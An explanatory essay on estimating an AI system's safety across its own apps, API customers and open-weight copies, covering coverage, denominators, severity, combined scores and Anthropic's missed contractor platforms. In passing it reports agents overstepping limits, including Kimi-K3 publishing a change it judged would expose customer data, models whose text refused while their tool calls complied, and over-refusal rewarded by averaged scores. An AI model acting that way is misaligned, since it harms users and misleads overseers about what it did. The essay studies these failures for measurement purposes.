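# Measuring the overall safety of an AI system used in many places, including ones its developer does not run

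## What it means to measure safety across deployments

A large AI model reaches people by several routes. Its developer, the organisation that trained it and is responsible for it, usually runs its own app. The developer also sells access, directly or through cloud hosts, to other companies that build the model into their products. Some developers also publish their model's parameters, so anyone can download and run a copy. An organisation that runs the model in its own product or work is a deployer, so a developer with an app is also a deployer.

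Measuring the safety of such a system means estimating how often and how badly it fails across all its uses. Assessors base this estimate on aggregate indicators, which are figures computed over many interactions, such as the share of conversations in which a given failure occurs. Much of the difficulty comes from the variety of deployment contexts. A deployment context is a setting in which the system runs, including its product, instructions, tools, users and operator. The same model can fail often in one context and rarely in another, and the developer can read records from only some of them.

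### Why one bad answer settles little

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, someone asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, when Michigan's 4th congressional district would vote and how to take part. Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). A voter who trusted that answer might have registered too late. But we can't tell from this one transcript whether Claude gets such questions wrong one time in three or one time in three million.

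Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, put voters' questions to seven chatbot products and counted the errors. In its October data, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter. Claude was wrong about one time in three, and ChatGPT about one time in ten. Comparing one bad transcript from each would not have revealed that difference in error rates.

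One weakness of the count is where the testers ran it. Anthropic told NPR that part of the test had used its programming interface (API), through which other companies' software reaches the model, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that its internal comparison of the API and the web version had given similar results. In 2024, Meta responded similarly to a test of its Llama 2 model. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Meta called Llama 2 a model for developers and said that the same prompts in its consumer product mostly led users to official sources. That may well be true of Meta's product, but it doesn't show what answers people got when they used Llama 2 through other developers' products.

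Test questions also differ from real use. In October 2026 Anthropic published figures from a random sample of 250,000 US conversations it had collected between 21 and 27 September. About 0.51% of them concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002%, or around five conversations, contained requests that broke the company's election rules (Financial Express, *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results*, 2026). The figures cover only Claude.ai, which Anthropic calls "our consumer app" (quoted in CNA, *Anthropic to add US voting information to Claude before midterms*).

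The 0.002% and the nonprofit's one in three can both be correct, because Anthropic counted improper requests among all conversations, while the nonprofit counted wrong answers among questions it had chosen. Multiplying one third by 0.51% would not give the share of conversations with a wrong voting answer, since the 0.51% includes many questions that have nothing to do with deadlines or polling places.

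### An example with numbers

Suppose an assistant handles 100 million conversations a month. Of these, 50 million take place in the developer's own app, 30 million through customers whose records the developer retains, and 15 million through customers who keep their own records. An estimated 5 million take place on copies that other people run. The developer has defined one type of failure and measured it where it could. It occurs in 2 per 10,000 conversations in the app and 5 per 10,000 conversations through customers whose records the developer retains. Nobody has measured it in the other two channels.

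Prevalence is the share of all units (conversations, users or actions) that show a given failure in a given period. Here the unit is the conversation and the period a month, so the prevalence in the app is 0.02%. Exposure is the amount of use against which the assessor counts failures, in other words the denominator of the rate. It matters because a rate and a number of failures can point in different directions, or exaggerate each other:

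- App: 50,000,000 × 2/10,000 = 10,000 failures a month.
- Customers with retained records: 30,000,000 × 5/10,000 = 15,000 failures a month.

The smaller channel produces more failures. Reading individual conversations is also a poor guide to overall safety. Someone who reads 1,000 random conversations from the app has about an 82% chance of finding no failures, since (1 − 0.0002)^1,000 ≈ 0.82. A critic who looks for failures has 10,000 new ones to find every month, so the two could reach opposite conclusions even if both report honestly.

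Coverage is the share of actual use that lies inside the sampling frame, the list of records from which an assessor can draw a sample. In the example, it is 80% if the developer's list of deployments is complete. The failure occurs 25,000 times in the 80 million covered conversations, or about 3.1 times per 10,000 conversations. This is the failure rate for the assistant as a whole only if the failure is equally common in the remaining 20 million conversations, and the developer has no evidence that it is.

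The overall figure also depends on the context mix, meaning the share of total use that falls in each context. If 10 million conversations moved from the app to the second channel and then failed at that channel's rate, monthly failures across the two would rise from 25,000 to 28,000, even though the model had not changed.

### What a deployer can change

The second channel might be two and a half times as bad as the first because the customers' users ask for different things. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that benchmark scores often fail to predict safety in a real deployment, because safety depends on who uses the system and for what. The deployer also has a good deal of control over safety. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* treats an agent, a model that acts through software, as four layers: the model, the harness (the software that runs it and feeds it instructions), the tools and the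 environment. A fault in any of the last three can undo good training in the model.

Instructions are the easiest thing to change, and changing them can have a very large effect that a deployer can't safely predict. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, then tried to get them to make forbidden tool calls (a tool call is a single action through software). Only a short passage at the end of the standing instructions varied. With no such passage, GPT-5.2 avoided every forbidden call in 31% of attempts. This rose to 73% when the passage told it to check authorisation first, and fell to 16% when the passage urged it to use its tools freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied much less, between 74% and 95%. Encouraging DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools had the opposite effect to the one seen in GPT-5.2, raising its safe share from 21% to 50%, mostly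 because it then called fewer tools of any kind.

Results also depend on the choice of tools and field. With the same neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 98% of attempts in employment and 49% in computer infrastructure. A model with tools can also fail in ways that don't show in a chat transcript. Even under the cautious instructions, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 cases in which the model's text declined the request while its tool calls carried it out.

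Harnesses bundle many of these choices. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared five harnesses on 212 programming tasks, each containing a trap, and counted a task as harmful if the agent did the specified damage in any of four runs. GLM-5.3 did the damage on 28.4% of tasks in one harness and 77.0% in another, although it completed harmless versions of the tasks equally often in both. For Claude Opus 4.8, the range was only 20.9% to 28.7%.

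Some of the harm comes from the harness's instructions. In one run, another model, Kimi-K3, wrote in its reasoning that a change would expose customers' data and that it should pause. It then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously and published the change anyway. But the instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation for GLM-5.3, because Kimi-K3's harm rate was only a few points higher in that harness than in the others. Feng and colleagues also ran two of the five harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, with permission checks off, so a deployer that leaves them on may see lower harm rates. These percentages don't measure how common harm is in ordinary work, where not every task contains a trap.

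Filters can decide the outcome of a safety test before the model runs. Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, sent 2,680 harmful prompts to each of 14 models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because their providers' moderation systems blocked every prompt. Those scores therefore reflect the filters, and a product without them could do much worse. Filters can also reduce harm without much change in what the model attempts. When Cartagena and Teixeira blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the tools' output, the models attempted such calls about as often as before, but leaks of personal data into their answers fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that counted only attempts would have rated the products with and without these filters as about equally safe.

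Human review also acts between the model's output and its consequences, but a deployer is free to drop the approval step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that most agent actions in Anthropic's data were low-risk and reversible, with restricted permissions or human involvement as safeguards.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the deployer chooses, alters a system more deeply than a deployer's other changes because it changes the model itself. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that the safety of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, does not automatically carry over to modified versions. A failure rate measured on the original model is therefore at best a starting guess for the modified copy.

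### Four kinds of access

A developer's ability to learn about these choices and act on them depends mainly on how the model reached the deployer. Pratt and Tanjaya contrast two cases in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*. A developer that serves a model through its own API can observe more of its use and respond to a fault immediately. When Meta released Llama 3 for download, it had little access to such information, and more of the responsibility passed to application developers and hosting services. For a full assessment, it helps to distinguish four cases. The entries below describe the usual arrangement in each, which individual contracts can change.

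| Kind of access | Monthly conversations in the example | What the developer sees | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own products | 50 million | Conversations, tool calls, user reports and product settings, within its privacy rules | Everything: model, instructions, tools, filters, human review |
| Customers with retained records | 30 million | Inputs and outputs that pass through its API, often including the customer's instructions; seldom the customer's own filters, its human review or what happened afterwards | The model, its own filters, its terms of use and the customer's access |
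| Customers whose records it does not hold | 15 million | Usually the volume of use, plus whatever the customer chooses or has agreed to report | The model versions on offer and the contract; its own filters only where it still controls the service |
| Copies run by others | 5 million (estimate) | Download counts, public reports and its own tests of the released model | Later releases, the licence and published advice; nothing in copies already downloaded |

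Developers already measure beyond their own apps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions from its programming product, Claude Code, and its public API, which correspond to the first two rows. The third row poses a different problem from the fourth, because the records may well exist but the customer has them. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) describes the same division more generally, with hosts, application providers, users and the people affected by a system each holding different information about it.

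### What NIST found

The most systematic survey of these problems is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues expanded an initial set of 23 papers to 87 and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal staff, companies, academics and civil society groups. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. It did not test any monitoring methods, so it is evidence of what practitioners and researchers found difficult in mid-2025.

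Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality
- security: where it is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines
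- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects promote human flourishing

Safety has no category of its own. The failure in the example might belong under functionality if it happens in ordinary use, or under security if users provoke it on purpose, and the two would need different responses.

Workshop participants said they lacked trusted guidelines and standards, and that it was often unclear what to monitor and how. They also lacked good reference data for checking whether outputs were right. These problems arise partly because useful measures differ from one use to the next. One participant complained that every use case had its own logic for producing metrics, which made it hard to share monitoring tools. This also seriously hinders assessment of a system across deployments, since two customers may each report a "failure rate" and mean different things by it.

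The other gap is in the arrangements for sharing information, which Rao and colleagues call immature. They cite earlier work on the basic problem, which is that a developer does not know how its model is used unless the deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customers, and passes the information on. Participants asked what information should pass in each direction along this chain, and under what circumstances. Deployers may also have reasons not to share, and Pratt and Tanjaya point to privacy restrictions and worries about competitors. For open-weight models there may be no deployer to ask, and one workshop participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

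## Choosing what to count

The developer in the example could compute hundreds of figures from its records. Only those that could change a decision are worth computing, so it helps to write down the decision first. Suppose the failure in the example is advice to take an unsafe dose of a medicine. Different decisions about the assistant then require different figures.

| Decision | What the developer needs to know | A suitable indicator |
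|---|---|---|
| Release a new version | Does it give unsafe doses more often than the current version? | Failure rates of both versions on the same test conversations |
| Restrict a feature or a customer | Is this context worse than the others? | Share of dose questions in that context that get an unsafe answer |
| Withdraw the assistant | How many people does it hurt, and how badly? | Severe failures a month, with evidence of injuries |
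| Reassure users | How likely is one person to get an unsafe dose? | Share of users who get at least one in a year |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for such questions: how many harmful events happen in a given period among a given group with a given opportunity for harm? A developer thinking of restricting the app might ask: of the app conversations each month in which someone asks how much of a medicine to take, in how many does the assistant recommend an unsafe dose?

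### From a question to a rate

"Unsafe dose" is too vague to count. The definition has to specify whether a dose just above the label's maximum counts, whether advice to ask a pharmacist cancels the failure, and whether a dose in a short story matters. It should be written before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen a bad rate can improve it by narrowing the definition. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, show how much a figure can change. They searched 777,000 conversations for users' hostility towards chatbots, and two detectors together flagged about 5% of user messages. A narrower combination flagged 3.0%, which fell to 0.90% after they corrected for false alarms.

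Severity levels need definitions too. A mild failure might be a dose slightly above the recommended one, and a severe failure might be a dose that could put an adult in hospital. The developer must also decide whether a conversation with five unsafe doses adds one or five to the numerator. The period matters because a yearly average can hide a fault that lasted two weeks.

The choice of denominator often makes the biggest difference. The app has 10,000 failures a month in 50 million conversations, or 2 per 10,000. If 500,000 of those conversations are about doses, the assistant gets 2% of dose questions wrong. The 2% is the better guide to whether it should answer such questions at all. If the app gained another 50 million conversations about programming, the rate over all conversations would halve, but the same number of people would get unsafe doses.

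The number of failures can also rise while the failure rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million US chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The failure rate therefore fell from 60% to 33% while the number of failures rose by two thirds. The rate is more useful for judging whether chatbots are getting better at these conversations, and the count for judging how many people need help. Both estimates are rough. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they put the probability that exposure rose while the failure rate fell at only 59%.

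### Tendency, failures, harm and safeguards

Suppose the model drafts an unsafe answer to 15,000 of the app's 500,000 dose questions, and a filter stops 5,000 of them. The other 10,000 reach users, and 100 of those users take the dose and fall ill. The developer could truthfully report that the model fails on 3% of dose questions, that 10,000 unsafe answers reached users, that 100 users fell ill, or that the filter stops one unsafe answer in three. Each of these figures needs its own evidence, although people often treat them as interchangeable measures of safety.

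Evidence about the model's tendency to fail comes from tests in which the assessor controls the prompts. These are good for comparing versions and poor for estimating how often users meet a failure, because testers usually choose hard cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both kinds of figure for an update to GPT-5, and warns that error rates on its tests don't represent ordinary traffic. The tests can also mislead about the size of an improvement:

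| Area | Fall in undesired answers on hard tests | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% (from 23% to 9% of answers) | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | about 80% |

The self-harm estimate by Mengesha and colleagues has the same weakness. They applied failure rates from OpenAI's results on deliberately challenging conversations to all conversations about self-harm, so their estimate of millions of failures is probably too high.

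To count the failures that users met, an assessor needs a sample of real conversations and a person or model to label them. Even a perfect count doesn't show how much harm the failures caused, because a user may ignore advice to take an unsafe dose, or a pharmacist may catch it. Measuring harm takes evidence from outside the transcripts, such as medical records, surveys, complaints or controlled trials. Public incident reports give only a minimum count of harm. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories from one incident database, they found one person harmed in the US in 2024 and four in 2025.

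*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a monitor cannot detect psychological harm directly, because such harm depends too much on the user and builds up over too many conversations. The paper instead counts eight observable behaviours of the model, including claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human company and promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence. A developer can measure these easily and change them, but still needs separate evidence that each behaviour is linked to harm. For example, a model could stop claiming emotions and its users might remain just as dependent on it.

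Testing the safeguards means sending known bad cases through the whole product and recording which are stopped, how quickly and by what. A developer should report these results separately because better filters can hide a worse model. If the number of unsafe doses a model drafted each month rose from 15,000 to 30,000, and the filter stopped 20,000 of them, 10,000 would still reach users, the same as before. Without the filter, the number reaching users would have doubled.

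### Messages, conversations, users and groups

OpenAI also published rates for the same problems per user and per message. It estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The message rates are lower because affected users also send many ordinary messages. The figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

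Rates per message give the most weight to the people who write the most. In the Replika transcripts that *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses, the mean length was 564 turns and the median only 30, so a few very long conversations dominate any count of turns. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) uses 391,562 messages from just 19 people, all of whom reported psychological harm. We can learn a lot about those people from such data, but very little about how common their experience is.

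A rate per conversation gives a long exchange no more weight than a short one, but it can make a common experience look rare. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, and every conversation carries the same independent risk, the share of users who meet it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a realistic n, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people, or about 244 each. Their histories don't all cover one year, but 244 will do as an illustration of a year's use. With a failure in 1 in 10,000 conversations:

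- 1 − (0.9999)^244 ≈ 2.4% of users, or about 1 in 41, meet the failure during the year.
- Someone who has 20 conversations a week, or 1,040 a year, has a 9.9% chance of meeting it.

The risk is unlikely to be equal across users. Sehgal and colleagues found that mental health made up 5.7% of conversations among people with at least moderate depressive symptoms and 3.1% among the rest, so some users would probably meet failures in that area repeatedly. If each affected user met the failure ten times a year on average, the same 1 in 10,000 conversations would involve only about 1 user in 410. The developer might respond with a general fix if 1 in 41 users met the failure once, and with help for those particular users if 1 in 410 met it ten times, but the conversation rate would be the same in both cases.

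To calculate a user rate directly, the developer has to know which conversations belong to the same person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) linked conversations by internet address, and acknowledges that this splits people who change devices and merges people who share a connection. Accounts in the developer's own app identify users more reliably. For the 30 million conversations that arrive through customers, the developer may see only the customer's account, in which case it needs the customer's help to calculate a user rate.

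For organised misuse, even the user is too small a unit. Suppose one group opens 40 accounts, asks five harmless-looking questions from each, and combines the answers into something dangerous. A grader could pass all 200 conversations and all 40 accounts. It is more useful to count the whole operation as one case and record its size and what it obtained. Evaluators can seldom calculate a rate for such operations, because attackers don't identify themselves and their failed attempts often go unreported. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

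### Harms that appear only across conversations

Dependence is hard to see in a single conversation. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a user who mentions depressive thoughts once with a user whose mentions form a trend over many sessions. In Sehgal and colleagues' study of ChatGPT users, the more depressed group sought support in twice as large a share of conversations as the others, and kept returning to the subject month after month. This difference doesn't show in how often ChatGPT pointed people towards professional help, which was in 16.9% of the relevant conversations with the more depressed group and 16.0% with the others. One of the study's measures tracks the repeated return to the subject directly, by counting, for each person active in at least six months, the months in which mental health took up more than 5% of their conversations.

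A measure like that shows a pattern of use, which may reflect distress that began elsewhere. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have hurt them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Controlled trials can separate the two explanations by assigning people to different versions of a chatbot, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that participants drop out and may behave differently when they know researchers will read their conversations.

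Slanted advice is a different problem, because the harm may be invisible even in one person's full history. Suppose a million people ask the assistant to choose between two equally good savings accounts, and it recommends the same bank 60% of the time. Each answer is defensible, but the bank gets 100,000 more recommendations than it would from an even split. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which classifies AI incidents, gives harms that exist only in aggregate their own category, separate from errors in a system's outputs. To find these harms, an assessor has to group conversations by question and compare the answers across many users.

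### The disempowerment study

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study of Claude.ai, is the largest published attempt at an indicator for this kind of harm. It defines an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Losing a skill or deferring to an expert doesn't count by itself.

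Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare this potential to the situation of a patient whose doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The potential for disempowerment exists even with a good doctor, who doesn't disempower anyone. They rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

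| Potential for | What "severe" means | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The choice of severity level changes how problems rank. Distorted actions are the most common problem at the moderate level and the least common at the severe level, so a developer that tracked only severe cases would rank them last.

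The sample was 1,499,397 random conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233 for Claude Opus 4.5 to rate. The rates still use the whole sample as the denominator, so they depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounted for around 40% of use.

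To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. These covered the three kinds of potential and four warning signs: vulnerability, attachment, dependence and treating Claude as an authority. Opus 4.5 matched the person exactly on 74% of the 350 labels and came within one level on 96%. The 96% figure offers limited reassurance because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe", and the headline rates depend on the boundary between those two levels. In a separate test of 5,000 conversations, the screening model discarded about 12% of those that the full ratings would have marked moderate or severe on at least one scale.

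Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that the potential distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgments in none. The signs appeared in roughly one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and one in fifty of those with moderate or severe potential for distorted actions. These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may not come back and say so, and people with a false belief may never notice it. The rates also depend on a model's interpretation of what users wrote.

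The study examined conversations separately, so it doesn't show what share of users were affected. Applying the earlier formula to a rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations, with 244 conversations per user a year, would imply that 17% of users have at least one conversation a year with severe potential for distorted beliefs. That estimate is probably far too high, because people who seek confirmation of a delusion are likely to do so repeatedly.

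To study the trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps these longer. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the high-risk topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain it. The study can't rule out a change in who leaves ratings as an explanation.

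The same ratings suggest that satisfaction is a poor safety indicator. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. It was above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

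### One score or several

Combining the indicators into one safety score would help a board that has to choose between two versions and can't easily weigh thirty rates. A fixed formula also makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best results. If safety were a single underlying quality that each test measured imperfectly, an average would be more accurate than any one test.

The available evidence is against treating safety as a single ability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and tested how many underlying abilities were needed to explain the results. A single ability explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted badly. Three abilities explained 77%. These were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The data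 didn't clearly settle whether there were two abilities or three.

Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests also tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful. The set contains five tests of refusal and only one of over-caution, so an average can reward a model for refusing too much. A model that scored 80 on all six would average 80. If it began refusing everything, it would score 100 on five and 0 on the other, and its average would rise to 83. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise reporting the abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

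Better weights can't remove the problem completely. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average can rank a system above one that does better on a critical measure. With four equally weighted measures, a system that scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 averages 0.75 and beats a system that scores 0.7 on everything, even if the 0 is for severe failures. Multiplying the scores and taking the fourth root fixes this case, because the first system then gets 0. But a system that scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 would still get 0.56 and beat one that scores 0.5 on everything.

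The choice of formula leaves plenty of room for argument or manipulation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines a safety score s with a capability score c, both out of 100, as s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, and lets the user set the weight w. A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets 90 when w is 0, 60 when w is 0.5 and 40 when w is 1. A reader who sees only the combined score of 60 can't tell how the model behaved, though there may be good reasons to treat a more capable model as more dangerous.

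Averaging one indicator across deployment contexts is easier to defend than combining indicators of different kinds of failure, because each context can be weighted by how much the system is used there. For different kinds of failure, it is safer to set a limit for each critical indicator first, then use a combined score only to rank the versions that meet every limit. A version of the assistant that gave too many severely unsafe doses would then fail, however truthful it was otherwise.

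## Listing the deployments and finding what is missing

A developer has to know every context in which people use the model before it can weight a failure rate by use or build a sampling frame, because it can't sample conversations from a deployment it hasn't listed. The 80% coverage in the example holds only if the developer's list is complete, which is a strong assumption. In 2026, Anthropic twice found that it had left out something important.

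### Building the list

Listing routes, meaning every way a request can reach any version of the model, is safer than listing only models. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic set out to assess its "activities as a whole" and listed all its models, but it overlooked the platforms on which about 50,000 contractors were using them. Products and customer accounts are easy to list. The routes below are easier to forget, though most leave a trace in records that someone keeps for another purpose.

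| Route | Where to look for it | Why its failures may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors who rate or write conversations | Contracts with vendors and the accounts issued to them | The usual filters may be off |
| Evaluations, including those that other organisations run | Test schedules, partner agreements, network logs | Testers often turn safeguards off to measure what the model can do |
| Staff, and agents working inside the company | Internal accounts, computing budgets | Agents may reach sensitive systems |
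| Partners with early or special access | Contracts, lists of exemptions | Some partners get reduced safeguards |
| Old versions and special variants | The list of versions that still answer requests | Training and filters may be out of date |

For each route, the developer should record the volume of use, the model version, the active safeguards, what the system logs, who holds the logs and who reviews them. Conversations, tool calls and safeguard alerts need separate entries, because a system can keep records of one and lose records of another. The developer should also list evaluations, but leave them out of the example's 100 million conversations because users don't encounter their failures. Evaluations need a separate indicator, since an agent under test can still damage real systems.

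The next step is to compare the list with a total that someone else compiled. Billing records are one option, but they leave out free users, staff and contractors. Computing records cover everything that runs on machines owned by the developer or its cloud hosts, which in the example is 95 million conversations a month. The other 5 million conversations, which take place on copies run by other people, appear in neither set of records.

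Suppose the developer's first draft of the list accounts for only 92 million of those 95 million conversations. The missing 3 million come from customers in the second channel who still use an old version of the model. Adding them raises that channel's count from 27 million to 30 million. Without the comparison, the developer would have divided 77 million covered conversations by 97 million instead of 100 million and reported 79% coverage instead of 77%. An incomplete list overstates coverage because it leaves the missing conversations out of the total.

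This check works best when both records count the same thing, such as requests. If the developer has to convert computing time into conversations, a 5% error in the conversion is nearly 5 million conversations, enough to hide the gap. Even a good comparison will miss small routes, some of which are dangerous, so it helps to list every setting that turns off a safeguard or a log, with a count of the traffic that runs under it.

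Developers should state coverage beside every rate they publish. In the example, the developer would report 3.1 failures per 10,000 conversations in the 80% of estimated use that it could sample, and name the two channels it could not sample. Findings of no failures should also state their coverage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that no model had broken out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, in recent internal evaluations that used Anthropic's own sandbox tools. Readers can tell from this wording that the finding doesn't extend to environments that outside partners built.

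### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Let c be coverage, r_in the failure rate inside the frame and r_out the rate outside it. The overall rate is

c × r_in + (1 − c) × r_out.

A random sample from the frame estimates r_in, however large it is. The difference between r_in and the overall rate is

(1 − c) × (r_in − r_out),

and the size of the sample appears nowhere in it. Suppose failures in the 20 million uncovered conversations occur 10 times per 10,000, which would add 20,000 failures a month to the 25,000 already known. The overall rate would then be 4.5 per 10,000, but the developer would go on measuring 3.1 even if it read all 80 million conversations in the frame.

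A larger sample can make the mistake harder to notice. With 10,000 conversations, the developer would expect to find about three failures and would know its estimate was rough. With a million, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.8 to 3.5 per 10,000, which looks precise but excludes the true figure.

When the sample has too few conversations from a context, the assessor can give each of them more weight, but weighting can't help when there are none.

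A missing context can matter even if it gets little use. If a context with 1% of use failed in 5% of its conversations, it would add 5 failures per 10,000 to the overall rate, more than the rest of the system combined. Missing contexts are also often unusual, because people tend to set up a separate route when they want different settings, and the ordinary monitoring may not cover it.

### The platforms missing from the February assessment

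AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use those judgments in training. Anthropic does this through what it calls human feedback platforms. In May 2025 it began deploying models with classifiers that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that these classifiers had not protected the feedback platforms until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges on the platforms during those eleven months. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

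The gap arose from a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no alerts from these platforms. They would also have received none if nobody had asked for anything dangerous. Comparing the number of exchanges each classifier had checked with the number served would have distinguished the two cases. The number checked would have been lower by an average of about 12 million a month.

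Because the transcripts themselves survived, Anthropic could go back over them. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that a person had sent in the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | No reading reported |
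| Deliberate red-teaming, in which people test a model with harmful requests | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is good evidence about the 62, but weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts, where real misuse could look much like the assigned work. The staff found nothing in 30 of those, but nearly one in ten of the 378 could still be a problem. Reading flagged transcripts also doesn't show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Dividing 1,197 by 133 million wouldn't give a failure rate, because the first figure counts transcripts and the second counts exchanges.

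The February report had rated the risk of individuals or small groups using the models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers among the protections behind that rating. But the assessment left out about 50,000 exempt people, who had been vetted by outside vendors. The August report acknowledged that many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated malicious actor.

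Anthropic now says that it did not consider the feedback platforms in February, and that the risk at that time was low rather than very low. (Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the new rating as "low but not negligible".) The review found no clear misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But the company also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as The Next Web quotes it, which helps explain the higher rating. That conclusion seems right, because a developer that discovers one forgotten route should expect to have forgotten others.

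A second example on the same platforms emerged soon after, in April 2026, when an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had been using models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers.

### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

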